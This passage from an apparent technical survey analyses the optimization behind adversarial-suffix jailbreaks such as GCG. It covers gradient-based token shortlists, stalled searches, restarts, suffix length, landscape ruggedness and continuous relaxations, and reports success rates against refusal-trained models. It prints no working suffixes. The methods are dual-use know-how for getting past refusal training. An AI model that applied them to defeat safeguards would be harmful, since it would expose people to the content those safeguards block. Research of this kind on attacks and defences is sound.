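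$$\rho_c = 1 - \frac{E[(a-b)^2]}{\mathrm{var}(a) + \mathrm{var}(b) + (E[a]-E[b])^2}$$

where $a$ is a token's rank by estimate, $b$ is its rank by exact loss, and $E$ and var are the mean and variance over all the pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none and −1 means that one order reverses the other. Both sets here contain the ranks 1 to 64, with the same mean and variance, so the coefficient reduces to the ordinary correlation between ranks.

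The result was 0.044. With 640 pairs, chance alone typically produces values about 0.04 above or below zero, so this is not evidence that the order within the top 64 is meaningful.

The gradient may still carry information, because all 64 tokens came from the extreme top of the ranking, and a correlation across a whole population nearly always shrinks within a narrow slice of it. Suppose that, across a vocabulary of 32,000, the estimated and true changes followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5. Among the 64 best-ranked tokens, the correlation would be only about 0.16. An overall correlation of 0.16 would shrink to about 0.044, the value that Li and colleagues found. Allowing for sampling error, the correlation across the whole vocabulary could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4.

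The result is also less certain because the suffix was a single token. A search with only one position to change can easily return to a token it has already used, so the ten snapshots may contain fewer than ten distinct cases. A 20-token suffix might also behave differently, since each of its tokens has less influence on the loss.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) looked at a wider range of ranks on a different task. They searched for prompts that strongly activate internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, rather than prompts that overcome refusal. Researchers find such features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of active directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognizable idea. One feature in the study responds to text about Marvel films, and another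 to words such as "bit" and "little". GCG can search for a prompt that activates a feature as it searches for a suffix, using the activation in place of the target loss.

For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues replayed the most and least successful of six GCG runs. At each step they drew 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates and recorded the rank of every swap that increased the activation. These improving swaps were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks. However, the best ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain, which means that the estimate occasionally identified an exceptionally good swap.

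They repeated the exercise with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and this time better-ranked tokens improved the activation more often. The top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. The two results are consistent with each other and with the concordance measurement. Across the whole vocabulary, the gradient separates better tokens from worse ones to some degree, but among the best-ranked few, rank is of little use for predicting which tokens will help.

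The shortlist leaves out some useful swaps, as a further set chosen without the gradient shows. These came from the model's own predictions of which tokens were likely at that point in the text. Many of the swaps that improved the activation had middling gradient estimates, and a noticeable group had some of the worst, so GCG would never have tested that group. Cardoso and colleagues found that it consisted mostly of punctuation and formatting tokens. Melamed and colleagues found that optimized prompts contain a lot of punctuation, so the undervalued tokens may be of a kind that is useful in these searches.

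Activating a feature may be a harsher test of the gradient than lowering a target loss. Some features respond to a single token, which Cardoso and colleagues compare to a needle in a haystack, so a search can't approach them gradually. The target loss sums over several tokens of the reply and can fall a little at a time. However, it depends on the output of the last layer, and the gradient may become less reliable as more layers separate the input from the objective. In the same study, GCG beat BEAST, a method that uses only forward passes and builds prompts from tokens the model considers likely, on 56.4% of 486 features. GCG did better on features in the early layers and BEAST did better in the last ones. This is consistent with the gradient becoming less reliable with depth, although features in later layers may differ in other ways too.

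### Penalizing distance and favouring direction

If long jumps cause the errors, penalizing them should improve the ranking. Li and colleagues added a term proportional to the distance between the old and new embeddings and repeated their test. Concordance rose from 0.044 to 0.285, far more than chance would explain. The penalty uses no information about the loss, so the improvement supports the Taylor account of the errors. But late in a search most swaps increase the loss, and swaps to nearby tokens may increase it less simply because they change the embedding less, which could also explain the improvement. Ranking by distance alone would show how much of the 0.285 is due to the gradient.

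Even at 0.285, the adjusted estimate accounts for only about 8% of the variation in true rank. The adjustment still seems to help the attack succeed. In the 2024 version of the paper, human annotators judged replies from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to 100 harmful requests. The full method succeeded on 34% of them, compared with 20% without the distance term.

A penalty proportional to distance can't match an error that grows with the square of the distance. In the toy case, a penalty of 2 per unit of distance correctly ranks A first, but a penalty of 0.5 still ranks C first. The right penalty depends on the slope and curvature, which vary between models and change during the search.

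Wu and colleagues impose a stricter limit. Their program searches for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model can't repeat when asked because it handles them so badly. It uses a first-order estimate of the model's uncertainty, but only for the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, and then computes exact values for the best eight. Across ten models, it found on average about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier methods did with the same number of tests. Those methods relied on patterns in the embeddings and didn't use gradients to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of considering only near neighbours. In the toy case, a token 0.1 away can lower the loss by at most 0.095, so a search confined to such tokens would get reliable estimates, but only of very small gains.

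Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, blame the way the estimate combines two quantities. If $\theta$ is the angle between the jump and the downhill direction, then

$$-g_i \cdot \delta = \lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

A token can score high because it lies in the right direction or just because it is far away, as B does in the toy case. Xu and colleagues argue for ranking tokens by direction first, then considering distance only among those that pass.

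If the loss were linear, a longer jump would reduce it more, and a score combining direction and jump length would be exactly right. The score misleads only because the loss curves. A rule that favours direction removes badly aimed jumps, but it doesn't prevent overshooting because it doesn't measure curvature. In the toy case, it would remove B but keep both A and C, which point the same way, and then rank C higher for its longer jump.

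A different remedy changes the gradient itself. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the search to an attack on an unfamiliar model. The gradient comes from a stand-in that accepts continuous inputs, while the real model accepts only tokens. Researchers who attack image classifiers have long faced a similar mismatch when they compute gradients on one network to fool another, so some of their corrections might help here.

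One such correction gives less weight to the part of the gradient that passes through a transformer's blocks. Each block adds its output to a running vector, so a signal can go through the block or around it along a skip connection. In GCG runs on the same Llama 2 chat model, the gradients along the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions at most blocks. Li, Guo and colleagues then changed one token of a prompt, recorded the internal states on each route, and inserted them into the model's computation on the original prompt. The loss changed much more when they inserted the states that had passed around the blocks. Reducing the weight of the gradient through the blocks raised the share of 100 requests for which the model produced the exact target from 54% to 72%.

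The altered gradient picks better swaps even though it is no longer the true derivative of the loss. The derivative describes infinitesimal changes, so it may not be the best linear guide to a jump between tokens. Suffixes that produced the target existed for the requests where GCG failed, and the altered gradient led to them, so GCG failed partly because of the swaps it proposed.

### What a weak filter is worth

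*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much the gradient helps GCG by comparing swaps proposed using a gradient with uniformly random swaps. The experiment used Llama 3 8B and 50 harmful requests. It also varied how GCG chose among the proposed swaps, using either the usual target loss or a new objective that takes into account how harmful a judge finds several generated replies.

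Random proposals did worst whichever way the search chose among the swaps, and the paper concludes that the gradient is "somewhat informative". But random proposals with the new objective beat by a wide margin standard GCG, which uses the gradient, so improving how swaps are chosen mattered more than using a gradient to propose them. The ordinary target-loss gradient also worked well for proposing swaps under the new objective, even though it is the gradient of a different function. The paper suggests that batches of 512 swaps are so large and varied that they usually include a useful one.

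If a gradient for the wrong objective will do, an approximate gradient for the right one might do as well. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, skip the backward pass and predict the gradient from $h$, the model's internal state at an intermediate layer, which the forward pass computes anyway. Their predictor is linear:

$$\hat{g} = A h + b, \qquad A = \Sigma_{gh} \Sigma_{hh}^{-1}$$

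Here $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance of the internal state, and $\Sigma_{gh}$ is the covariance between the gradient and the internal state. The paper proves that the formula gives the lowest possible mean squared error of any predictor based on $h$ in an idealized network, where the state and the gradient follow a joint Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances for every input. For real models, the formula gives only the best linear predictor, and the researchers fit a slightly simplified version of it to data. Before fitting, they scale every gradient to length 1, which discards its magnitude but doesn't change the ranking of tokens at each position. GCG uses only this ranking to build its shortlists.

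They trained a predictor for each model and set of requests, using suffixes from earlier GCG runs, and tested it on new requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The searches ran for only 25 steps. For comparison, they also tried random suffixes with no search. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Requests and model | Random suffix | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
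|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| HarmBench, Llama-2-7B | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| JailbreakBench, Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

On a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the search succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests with the exact gradient and 4.4% with the predicted one. It succeeded on no JailbreakBench requests with either gradient. All the differences between the two gradients fall within the margins of error, which are about 5 points for the larger HarmBench set and up to 10 for JailbreakBench. The search processed requests 1.5 to 3 times as fast with the predicted gradient.

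These results alone don't show that the gradient's predictions are good, because the exact and predicted versions would also tie if the gradient contributed nothing. The comparison with random suffixes doesn't settle this. Those suffixes went to the model without any exact checks, so any difference could come from the checking rather than the proposals. In the Llama 3 experiment, random proposals did worse even with exact checks, which makes it less likely that the gradient contributed nothing, but that experiment used a different model and much longer searches.

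In a separate test, Ciosek and colleagues altered the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B directly and compared their predicted gradients with the exact ones. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, or angles of roughly 65 to 71 degrees. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the predictor captured some of the exact gradient's direction but missed much of it.

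Greater accuracy didn't reliably bring more success. On HarmBench, a predictor trained on the other collection had a cosine of 0.33 and a success rate of 20.7%, while one trained on HarmBench itself had a higher cosine, 0.39, but a success rate of only 12.6%. The exact gradient's success rate was 6.1%. On JailbreakBench, with a different way of taking the step, the exact gradient succeeded on 22% of requests and the predicted gradient on 4%. Some of the poor results for exact gradients may be due to the settings, which the researchers tuned for predicted gradients.

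Even a gradient this imprecise can save work. As a rough calculation, take the bell-curve model from before, with an overall correlation of 0.16 between estimated and true changes. A token among the 64 with the best estimates has about a 3.3% chance of being among the best 1% at its position, compared with 1% for a token picked at random. Finding one of these swaps therefore takes about 30 exact checks on average, instead of 100 with random proposals. With a correlation of 0.4, it would take about eight. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so even the weaker filter saves many times more compute than it uses within one batch.

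The gradient saves more compute when each candidate swap takes more compute to test. With a small model and a short target, a searcher can make up for bad proposals by testing more of them, so dropping the gradient does relatively little harm. Testing takes more compute when the model is large or when scoring a suffix requires generating whole replies, and the gradient is then well worth using as a filter, even though it is wrong most of the time. It still limits the search to less than 1% of the available swaps at each step and excludes some that would have lowered the loss.

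## Where does the search get stuck?

GCG's gradient shortlists cover less than 1% of the possible swaps, so a search can stop improving while a better suffix is still one swap away. Papers often call any such stall a local minimum. For example, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) uses the term for GCG runs that keep iterating without lowering the loss or finding a successful suffix. By the definitions used here, those runs have stalled but may not have reached a local optimum.

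### Stalls and local optima

Certifying a local optimum takes $L(V-1)$ loss evaluations. For a 20-token suffix, that is 639,980 evaluations, two and a half times as many as an entire 500-step GCG run makes, so searches skip the check. It is sometimes practical in other fields. *RPEG* (2026) describes a search for efficient ways to spread a model's training over many processors. The search ends by testing the neighbours of its final plan, because a random search may have missed some of them. Many need no new evaluation because the search has already scored them.

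A suffix search samples instead. If a fraction $f$ of the swaps would lower the loss and the search tries $n$ of them at random, the chance that it finds none is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If one swap in 1,000 would improve the suffix, about 640 better suffixes are one swap away. A step that tries 128 swaps would still find none 88% of the time, and a step that tries 512 would find none 60% of the time. Even ten steps of 128 swaps from the same suffix would all fail 28% of the time.

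By the same formula, if 512 swaps drawn from the whole neighbourhood all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.6% of swaps would help. Up to about 3,700 better suffixes could still exist. GCG draws only from its shortlists, so its failed batches are even weaker evidence about the rest of the neighbourhood.

Stalls also grow longer as a search succeeds, even when it hasn't reached a local optimum. In the most rugged landscape possible, every suffix gets its loss at random. From a suffix that beats 99.9% of the others, one swap in 1,000 improves the loss. Each improvement lands at a random point among the better suffixes, so on average it halves the share of swaps that still help, and the typical wait for the next improvement doubles. Yet only one suffix in 639,981 is a local optimum in this landscape, because a local optimum must have a lower loss than all 639,980 of its neighbours.

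GCG can also leave a local optimum, because it moves to the best suffix in each batch even when that raises the loss. To return, it must draw the swap that undoes the move. A batch of 512 from 5,120 shortlisted swaps includes that swap about 10% of the time, or never if the old token has dropped off the shortlist. GCG is therefore more likely to move away from an optimum than to stay at it. When a run stalls, the lowest loss found so far has stopped falling, but the current suffix may still be changing at every step.

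### Different ends from the same start

An arbitrary choice early in a search can determine where it ends. In the invented table of 64 suffixes, swapping one letter of aad can give either aab or dad, which both have a loss of 4. Always taking the best swap leads from aab to the trap at abb, but from dad to the global optimum, ddd.

Cardoso and colleagues measured this dependence in their searches for prompts that activate a feature of Gemma 2 2B. They chose 50 features, mostly ones on which GCG had struggled, and two starting prompts, a fluent one written by the model and one made of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each prompt and divided the difference between the best and worst results by the highest activation the feature reached on ordinary text. The median was 0.20, so the best and worst runs from the same prompt often differed by at least a fifth of that reference activation.

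The starting prompt also mattered, though less decisively. The fluent start led to a higher activation than the random one in 62% of configurations. If each of the 50 features counts as one configuration, that is 31 wins, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often in about 6% of 50-toss trials. Cardoso and colleagues chose these two prompts because they had the best and worst average results of six in an earlier experiment, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a typical choice of start matters. With only one prompt of each kind, it also can't establish that fluency caused the difference. The researchers then added a penalty for unlikely text to the objective to test whether it would smooth away narrow traps, but stronger penalties made the search worse.

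Cardoso and colleagues conclude that GCG tends to fall into different local minima. The spread in their results shows that a run's path affects where it ends, but not why it stopped there. Their version of GCG tried 32 swaps per prompt at each step. If one swap in 1,000 would help, a step would include no helpful swaps 97% of the time, so two runs could finish far apart just because one happened to try more helpful swaps before the steps ran out.

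The starting point also seems to matter for refusal, but the two figures can't be applied to it. A feature may respond to a single token, while many different suffixes may get a model to comply, so a search against refusal has more ways to recover from a bad path. But compliance is a yes-or-no result, and a small difference in final loss can decide it. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, found that a search on a hard request succeeded more often when it began from a suffix that already worked on an easier one. This supports the idea that the starting point matters, but it doesn't show how much the results of runs from the same start differ, which is what the 0.20 describes.

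Average success rates can hide this variation. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG ten times per request on three models. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate had a standard deviation of only 2 to 5 percentage points. An average that steady could come from the same requests succeeding every time or from different ones succeeding each time, and restarting helps only in the second case.

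### When restarting wins

If luck early in a run matters so much, several short searches might do better than one long search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the same total number of updates. The short searches shared part of the budget, and the most promising ones received the rest. Several short searches generally beat one long one for all three GCG-style methods tested, but beyond some point, adding more searches made the results worse.

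This comparison measures success on seven models that the search never used, with one suffix shared by many requests, so it doesn't directly show that short searches reach lower losses. Part of the gain comes from how the method chooses among the finished suffixes. On the model used for the search, the full method raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%, but only to 55.0% when the final choice relied on average loss alone. The short searches also took less than half the time despite an equal number of updates, so the budgets may have differed in some other way. The error bars for a repeat with a second search model are labelled as placeholders, so the reliability of that repeat is unknown.

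A simple model explains why the number of searches can be too small or too large. Suppose each run costs $b$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the searcher keeps restarting until one works. Write $C$ for the expected total cost. The first run always costs $b$. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and the searcher faces the same expected cost again:

$$C = b + (1-p)\,C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C = \frac{b}{p}$$

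This slightly overstates the cost if a successful run can stop early. Longer runs succeed more often, so $p$ depends on $b$, and the best run length is the one with the lowest ratio. In an invented example:

| Steps per run ($b$) | Chance of success ($p$) | Expected total steps ($b/p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 2,500 |
| 250 | 20% | 1,250 |
| 500 | 30% | 1,667 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 2,500 |

Stopping at 100 steps is too early because most runs haven't made meaningful progress by then, but 1,000 steps is too long because most of the later steps go to runs that have already stalled.

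After a failed run of $b$ steps, the searcher can continue it for another $b$ or start afresh. Write $p(b)$ for the chance that a run succeeds within $b$ steps. Restarting gives the better chance over the next $b$ steps if

$$\frac{p(2b)-p(b)}{1-p(b)} < p(b)$$

The left side is the chance that a run that has failed so far will succeed if continued. In the example, a run that has failed for 250 steps has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in the next 250, compared with 20% for a new run, so restarting is better. If a search accepts only improvements and has reached a true local optimum above the loss it needs, the left side is zero, and restarting is better whenever a new run has any chance of success. If the search has only stalled, hundreds of improving swaps may remain, and restarting would lose the progress that led to them.

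The formula gives an average, but individual searches vary widely. With $p$ at 20%, the expected number of runs is five, but about a third of searches will still have failed after five runs, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes 14. The formula also requires the value of $p$ for the specific request. Suppose runs succeed 50% of the time on half of the requests and 1% of the time on the other half. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 25.5% gives about four runs per request, but the true average is 51, because hard requests take an average of 100 runs each. Where no working suffix exists, $p$ is zero and no number of restarts will succeed.

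The runs must also be independent. *RPEG* warns that random restarts waste effort on plans that earlier runs found. With $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, two runs will rarely end at the same one, but if every start tends to lead towards the same poor region, extra runs add less than the formula predicts.

In the 64-suffix table, a search that starts from a random suffix, always takes the best swap and breaks ties at random reaches the global optimum, ddd, 58% of the time. If the search restarts after each failure, it therefore takes 1.7 runs on average to find ddd.

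The search can also escape the trap through simulated annealing, which accepts a swap that raises the loss by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. The swap from abb to abd raises the loss from 2 to 5, after which two improving swaps lead to ddd. When that first swap is proposed, the search accepts it 5% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 0.25% of the time at 0.5. A higher temperature speeds up the escape but also makes the search more likely to leave ddd once it gets there.

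*Escaping Local Minima* (Ramachandran and Krishnamachari, 2026) derives the expected time to escape a basin in one-dimensional landscapes with one or two basins, given the temperature, the shape of the basins and how far each move can reach. With those quantities for a suffix landscape, one could calculate whether to keep a stuck search running or restart it, but nobody has mapped the basins of such a landscape.

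Tan and colleagues tried annealing on a small Llama 3.2 model. When they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6%. Under a stricter model judge, the change was within the margin of error, and the more random of their two settings did worse on both measures. GCG already accepts a higher loss when no candidate in a batch is better, which may be why annealing added so little.

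### Longer suffixes

A longer suffix can make the search less successful, even though it gives the search more tokens to change and, if the vocabulary contained a token with no effect, could never worsen the best possible loss. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested suffixes of different lengths on one open model, using 1,000 iterations of random search. This method changes a few adjacent tokens at a time and keeps the change if the target becomes more likely. The success rate first rose with length, was close to its best at about 25 tokens, then fell, and was lowest at 60. The researchers attributed the fall to a complex loss landscape.

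A fixed budget alone shouldn't make the longer suffix do worse, although it seems to offer a simpler explanation. Going from 25 tokens to 60 multiplies the number of neighbours by 2.4, so if each iteration changed one token, each position would get about 17 tries instead of 40. But the first few tries at a position usually lower the loss more than later ones. If every position contributed separately to the loss, and with the same strength at any length, moving some tries from old positions to new ones would let the longer suffix reach a lower loss on the same budget.

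Longer suffixes must therefore break one of those two assumptions. Each token may have less influence because the model spreads its attention over more of them, as in Yu and colleagues' limit on short prompts. The search then tries fewer swaps at each position and gains less from each successful one. The tokens may also interact, so a swap in a longer suffix has to work with more of the other tokens and is more likely to undo something that already worked. Either effect can produce the fall, but only interaction makes the landscape more rugged, and the length experiment can't distinguish between the two.

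Later results don't agree on the best suffix length. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens did best on the model used for the search, a range that includes the worst length in the 2024 test. The two tests used different models and search methods. If longer suffixes mainly need more search, the best length should grow with the search budget and the quality of the search, and no single length will be best across studies.

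*LARGO* (2025) is consistent with that. It optimizes continuous vectors inside the model instead of swapping tokens. On Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, its success rate rose with each increase in suffix length, from 13% at 50 tokens to 65% at 300. Long suffixes evidently don't have to be worse. The fall in 2024 may have come from searching by token swaps, but *LARGO* differs in too many other ways to confirm this.

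Longer suffixes can also work less well on models or cases that weren't used to optimize them. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens worked better than longer ones on models that the search hadn't used. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* studied attacks that hide instructions in the text a model processes, with one suffix shared by many cases. Lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens to 25 reduced the success rate on new cases to 64.1%, and a 30-token suffix succeeded on 45.5%. Both papers tentatively attribute this to overfitting, in which the additional tokens exploit peculiarities of the model or cases used in the search. A search can overfit without getting stuck, because its loss may keep falling while success on other models or cases declines.

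Defenders may not need to train against suffixes of every length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) found that training a model against suffixes of 20 or 30 tokens also protected it against longer ones. Training against 50-token suffixes took about 30% to 60% longer. The result suggests that the long suffixes found by these searches exploit much the same weaknesses as short ones.

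### Has anyone measured the ruggedness?

The standard measure is the autocorrelation $\rho(k)$ defined earlier, the correlation between losses $k$ random swaps apart. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* condenses it into a correlation length,

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho(1)}$$

If the correlation falls by the same factor with each swap, the correlation length $\tau$ is the number of swaps after which the correlation has fallen to about 0.37. The correlation length is about 19 swaps when $\rho(1)$ is 0.95, the highest value possible for a 20-token suffix. When $\rho(1)$ is 0.5, it is 1.4 swaps, and suffixes a few swaps away would give a search little information about a suffix.

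Researchers have made such measurements in other fields. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) counted the local optima among software configurations and computed the autocorrelation along random walks, and both measures indicated highly rugged landscapes. Random walks suit a suffix search less well because they mostly visit suffixes that any search would reject. To avoid the same problem with evolving neural networks, *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) used walks that favour better candidates, as a real search does. It also classified a landscape as smooth if the correlation exceeded 0.15, a threshold borrowed from a different measure. By that rule, the 64-suffix table, with a correlation of 0.18, would count as smooth even though it contains a trap.

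For prompts, the closest thing to a direct measurement concerns ordinary tasks. *SAGE* collected between 58 and 96 prompts per task from its own optimization runs and compared the differences in their accuracy with the cosine distances between their embeddings. Fitting a curve to these differences gives a range $a$, with an implied correlation at distance $d$ of

$$\rho(d) = e^{-d/a}$$

The range was 0.17 for translating descriptions of financial formulas into code, 0.18 for an agent working with everyday apps, and 0.66 for labelling terms in financial text. At a distance of 0.1, the implied correlation was about 0.56 for the first two tasks and 0.86 for the third. The first two tasks were about equally rugged, but different search methods worked best on them, so ruggedness alone didn't determine the best method.

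These values can't be used to estimate the ruggedness of a suffix landscape. The prompts were readable instructions, often thousands of tokens long, and a language model rewrote each one as a whole. All of them had also ranked among the best in their runs, so the fit excludes the poor prompts that a search would have to pass through.

No published study appears to have measured how target loss correlates across token swaps on a model trained to refuse. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead mapped refusal on a 25-by-25 grid, placing prompts by how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed, and recorded the most harmful result found in each cell. On Llama 3 8B, 93.9% of the filled cells exceeded the paper's threshold for harm. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 64.3% did, in a patchwork where small shifts in wording could change the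 outcome. The paper states that its claims of smoothness don't refer to distance in token edits. Keeping only the worst result per cell can also make a map look smoother than the results of individual prompts.

*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes a test closer to a suffix search. Researchers added random noise to prompt embeddings and found that prompts with GCG suffixes were more sensitive to it than benign prompts. Working suffixes may therefore sit in narrow valleys. But a search selected these prompts for an extreme result, so almost any disturbance will make them less effective, whereas benign prompts were not selected this way. The noise also moves embeddings to points that correspond to no token.

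Most claims that refusal landscapes are rugged are inferred from failed searches. Tan and colleagues inferred that larger models have more complex, less convex landscapes because GCG's success rate, under the strict judge, fell from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 39.9% at one billion and 4.0% at 20 billion. But the three models came from different developers and were trained to refuse in different ways. Each run also made only about 20,000 exact evaluations, 8% of the original GCG budget. Fewer working suffixes, a higher starting loss or too short a search could each produce the same decline even on a perfectly smooth landscape.

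A high final loss is just as ambiguous. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), GCG ran for the same number of steps on two models and ended at an average loss of 0.05 on Mistral-7B and 1.67 on Llama 3.1 8B. These averages don't show whether the Llama runs had reached optima, had stalled or were still improving. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models repeated attempts on the same request and assumes an extremely rugged landscape by analogy with the physics of glass. Its predictions may fit the success rates it describes, but a good fit wouldn't establish that the landscape of token swaps is rugged.

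Measuring the correlation between a suffix's loss before and after a random swap would take little computing. One swap in each of 1,000 suffixes requires 2,000 loss evaluations, less than 1% of a standard GCG run. If the true correlation were 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by 0.02 or 0.03. Testing another 10,000 random swaps at a single stalled suffix, about 4% of a run, would show whether more than about one swap in 3,000 could still lower its loss.

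## What happens when tokens are replaced by continuous vectors?

Much of the difficulty so far comes from having to jump from one token to another. A relaxation lets the search use inputs that aren't tokens, so ordinary gradient descent can take steps as small as necessary. The hard part is then converting the result back to text.

### Blends and free vectors

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, relaxed the choice of token into a weighted blend. Each position $i$ gets one weight for every token in the vocabulary, with

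$$z_{iv} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{v=1}^{V} z_{iv} = 1$$

and the model's input vector $u_i$ becomes a weighted average of the embeddings. The possible lists of weights form a simplex, a shape whose corners are the one-hot vectors. With two tokens it is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle.

A looser relaxation drops the weights and lets $u_i$ be any vector in the embedding space. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used it in *Soft Prompt Threats*, with no limit on how far the vectors could move from real token embeddings. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where each embedding has 4,096 entries, a search over 20 positions adjusts 81,920 numbers.

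Only the corners of the simplex correspond to real text. A blend that is 99% one token still isn't something a user can type. Among free vectors, only the rows of the embedding table are tokens. Since every token string is also a blend, and every blend is also a list of vectors,

$$\min_{\text{vectors}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \min_{\text{blends}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \min_{\text{tokens}} \mathcal{L}$$

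so a relaxation can lower the best possible loss but never raise it.

### The rounding gap

Suppose the suffix has one position and the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b. Let $w$ be the weight on b, and let the loss be

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = 1 + 20\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Token a ($w = 0$) and token b ($w = 1$) both have a loss of 6, while an equal blend of the two has a loss of 1. Gradient descent finds the blend easily, but rounding it to either token raises the loss by 5, which is the rounding gap. The curvature that causes this gap also makes the first-order estimate inaccurate. At a, the estimate predicts that swapping to b will lower the loss by 20, but the swap leaves the loss unchanged.

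Rounding can also miss a better token. If a third token c has a loss of 3, but no blend containing c has a loss below 1, the search still settles halfway between a and b, and rounding gives one of those two instead of c.

The gap exists because the model computes the loss of an average embedding, which differs from the average of the tokens' losses. If the search instead drew each token at random according to the weights and minimized the expected loss, the half-and-half blend would score 6, the same as its corners. With the other positions held fixed, the expected loss is linear in each position's weights, so moving all the weight to the best token there never raises it. Some token string therefore always does at least as well as the best blend, which removes the gap. The local optima would remain. In the 64-suffix table, abb would still be one, because shifting a little weight from it to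 any neighbour would raise the expected loss. Computing the expected loss exactly would also require the loss of every possible suffix.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) notes that moving a well-trained continuous prompt to its nearest tokens strongly degrades its performance, which *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls the "projection gap". The nearest tokens may be almost unrelated to what a vector does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) took five classification tasks and 62 arbitrary texts, and trained continuous prompts to solve each task while staying nearest to each text. On four of the tasks, the nearest tokens matched at least 94% of the chosen text, and accuracy fell by less than 2%.

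A search can reduce the gap by rounding as it goes. Geisler and colleagues limited how widely the weight at each position could spread across tokens, rounded the blend after every step and kept the best token string found. On one request to Falcon-7B, the method reduced the candidates from about 65,000 tokens per position to about ten. That still leaves about $10^{20}$ combinations for a 20-token suffix, and the best rounded string sometimes went many steps without improving.

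### Comparing success on the same models

The cleanest comparison uses a harmless goal. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for 20-position suffixes that would make a model answer English prompts in German. In place of the target loss, the search tried to reproduce the internal activity caused by a steering vector, a direction that pushes a model towards some behaviour when added to its internal state. Free vectors and tokens had the same objective and the same 30 prompts, at two strengths of the steering vector:

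| Model and strength | Free vectors | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 1 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strength 1 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strength 2 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

When Akar rounded the free vectors to their nearest tokens, none of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer. But the token search succeeded on many of the same prompts, so working suffixes existed that rounding did not find.

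Akar attributes the difference at strength 1 to the restriction to tokens. For Gemma, though, much of it must come from the search or its objective. The token search got German answers to 16 of the 30 prompts at strength 1 and to 26 at strength 2, so at least ten of its failures at strength 1 were on prompts for which a working suffix existed. Chance also plays a part, since repeating the strength-1 search with higher numerical precision raised the count from 16 to 21. The result in the last row of the table arose because the free vectors drove Qwen's internal activity to extremes, and it often returned an empty answer. A relaxed search can reach a lower loss than a token search and still do worse at the task.

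Comparisons on refusal are harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues report that free vectors eventually succeeded on every harmful request to Llama 2, while GCG succeeded on 56% in Zou and colleagues' tests. But Schwinn and colleagues counted a request as a success if any reply generated during the search complied. When they counted only the first reply that opened with the target, the success rate was 68.5%, so much of the apparent advantage comes from repeated attempts. On Vicuna, GCG had already succeeded on 99% of requests, which left little room for improvement.

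Searching among blends can also find effective token strings. With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues' rounded strings succeeded on 87% of 100 requests and GCG on 83%, as judged by the absence of refusal phrases. SODA, which also searches among blends, recovered hidden inputs far more often than GCG did. The rounding gap therefore depends on the particular blend, and a search that checks its rounded strings as it runs can often overcome it.

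### What a relaxed result proves

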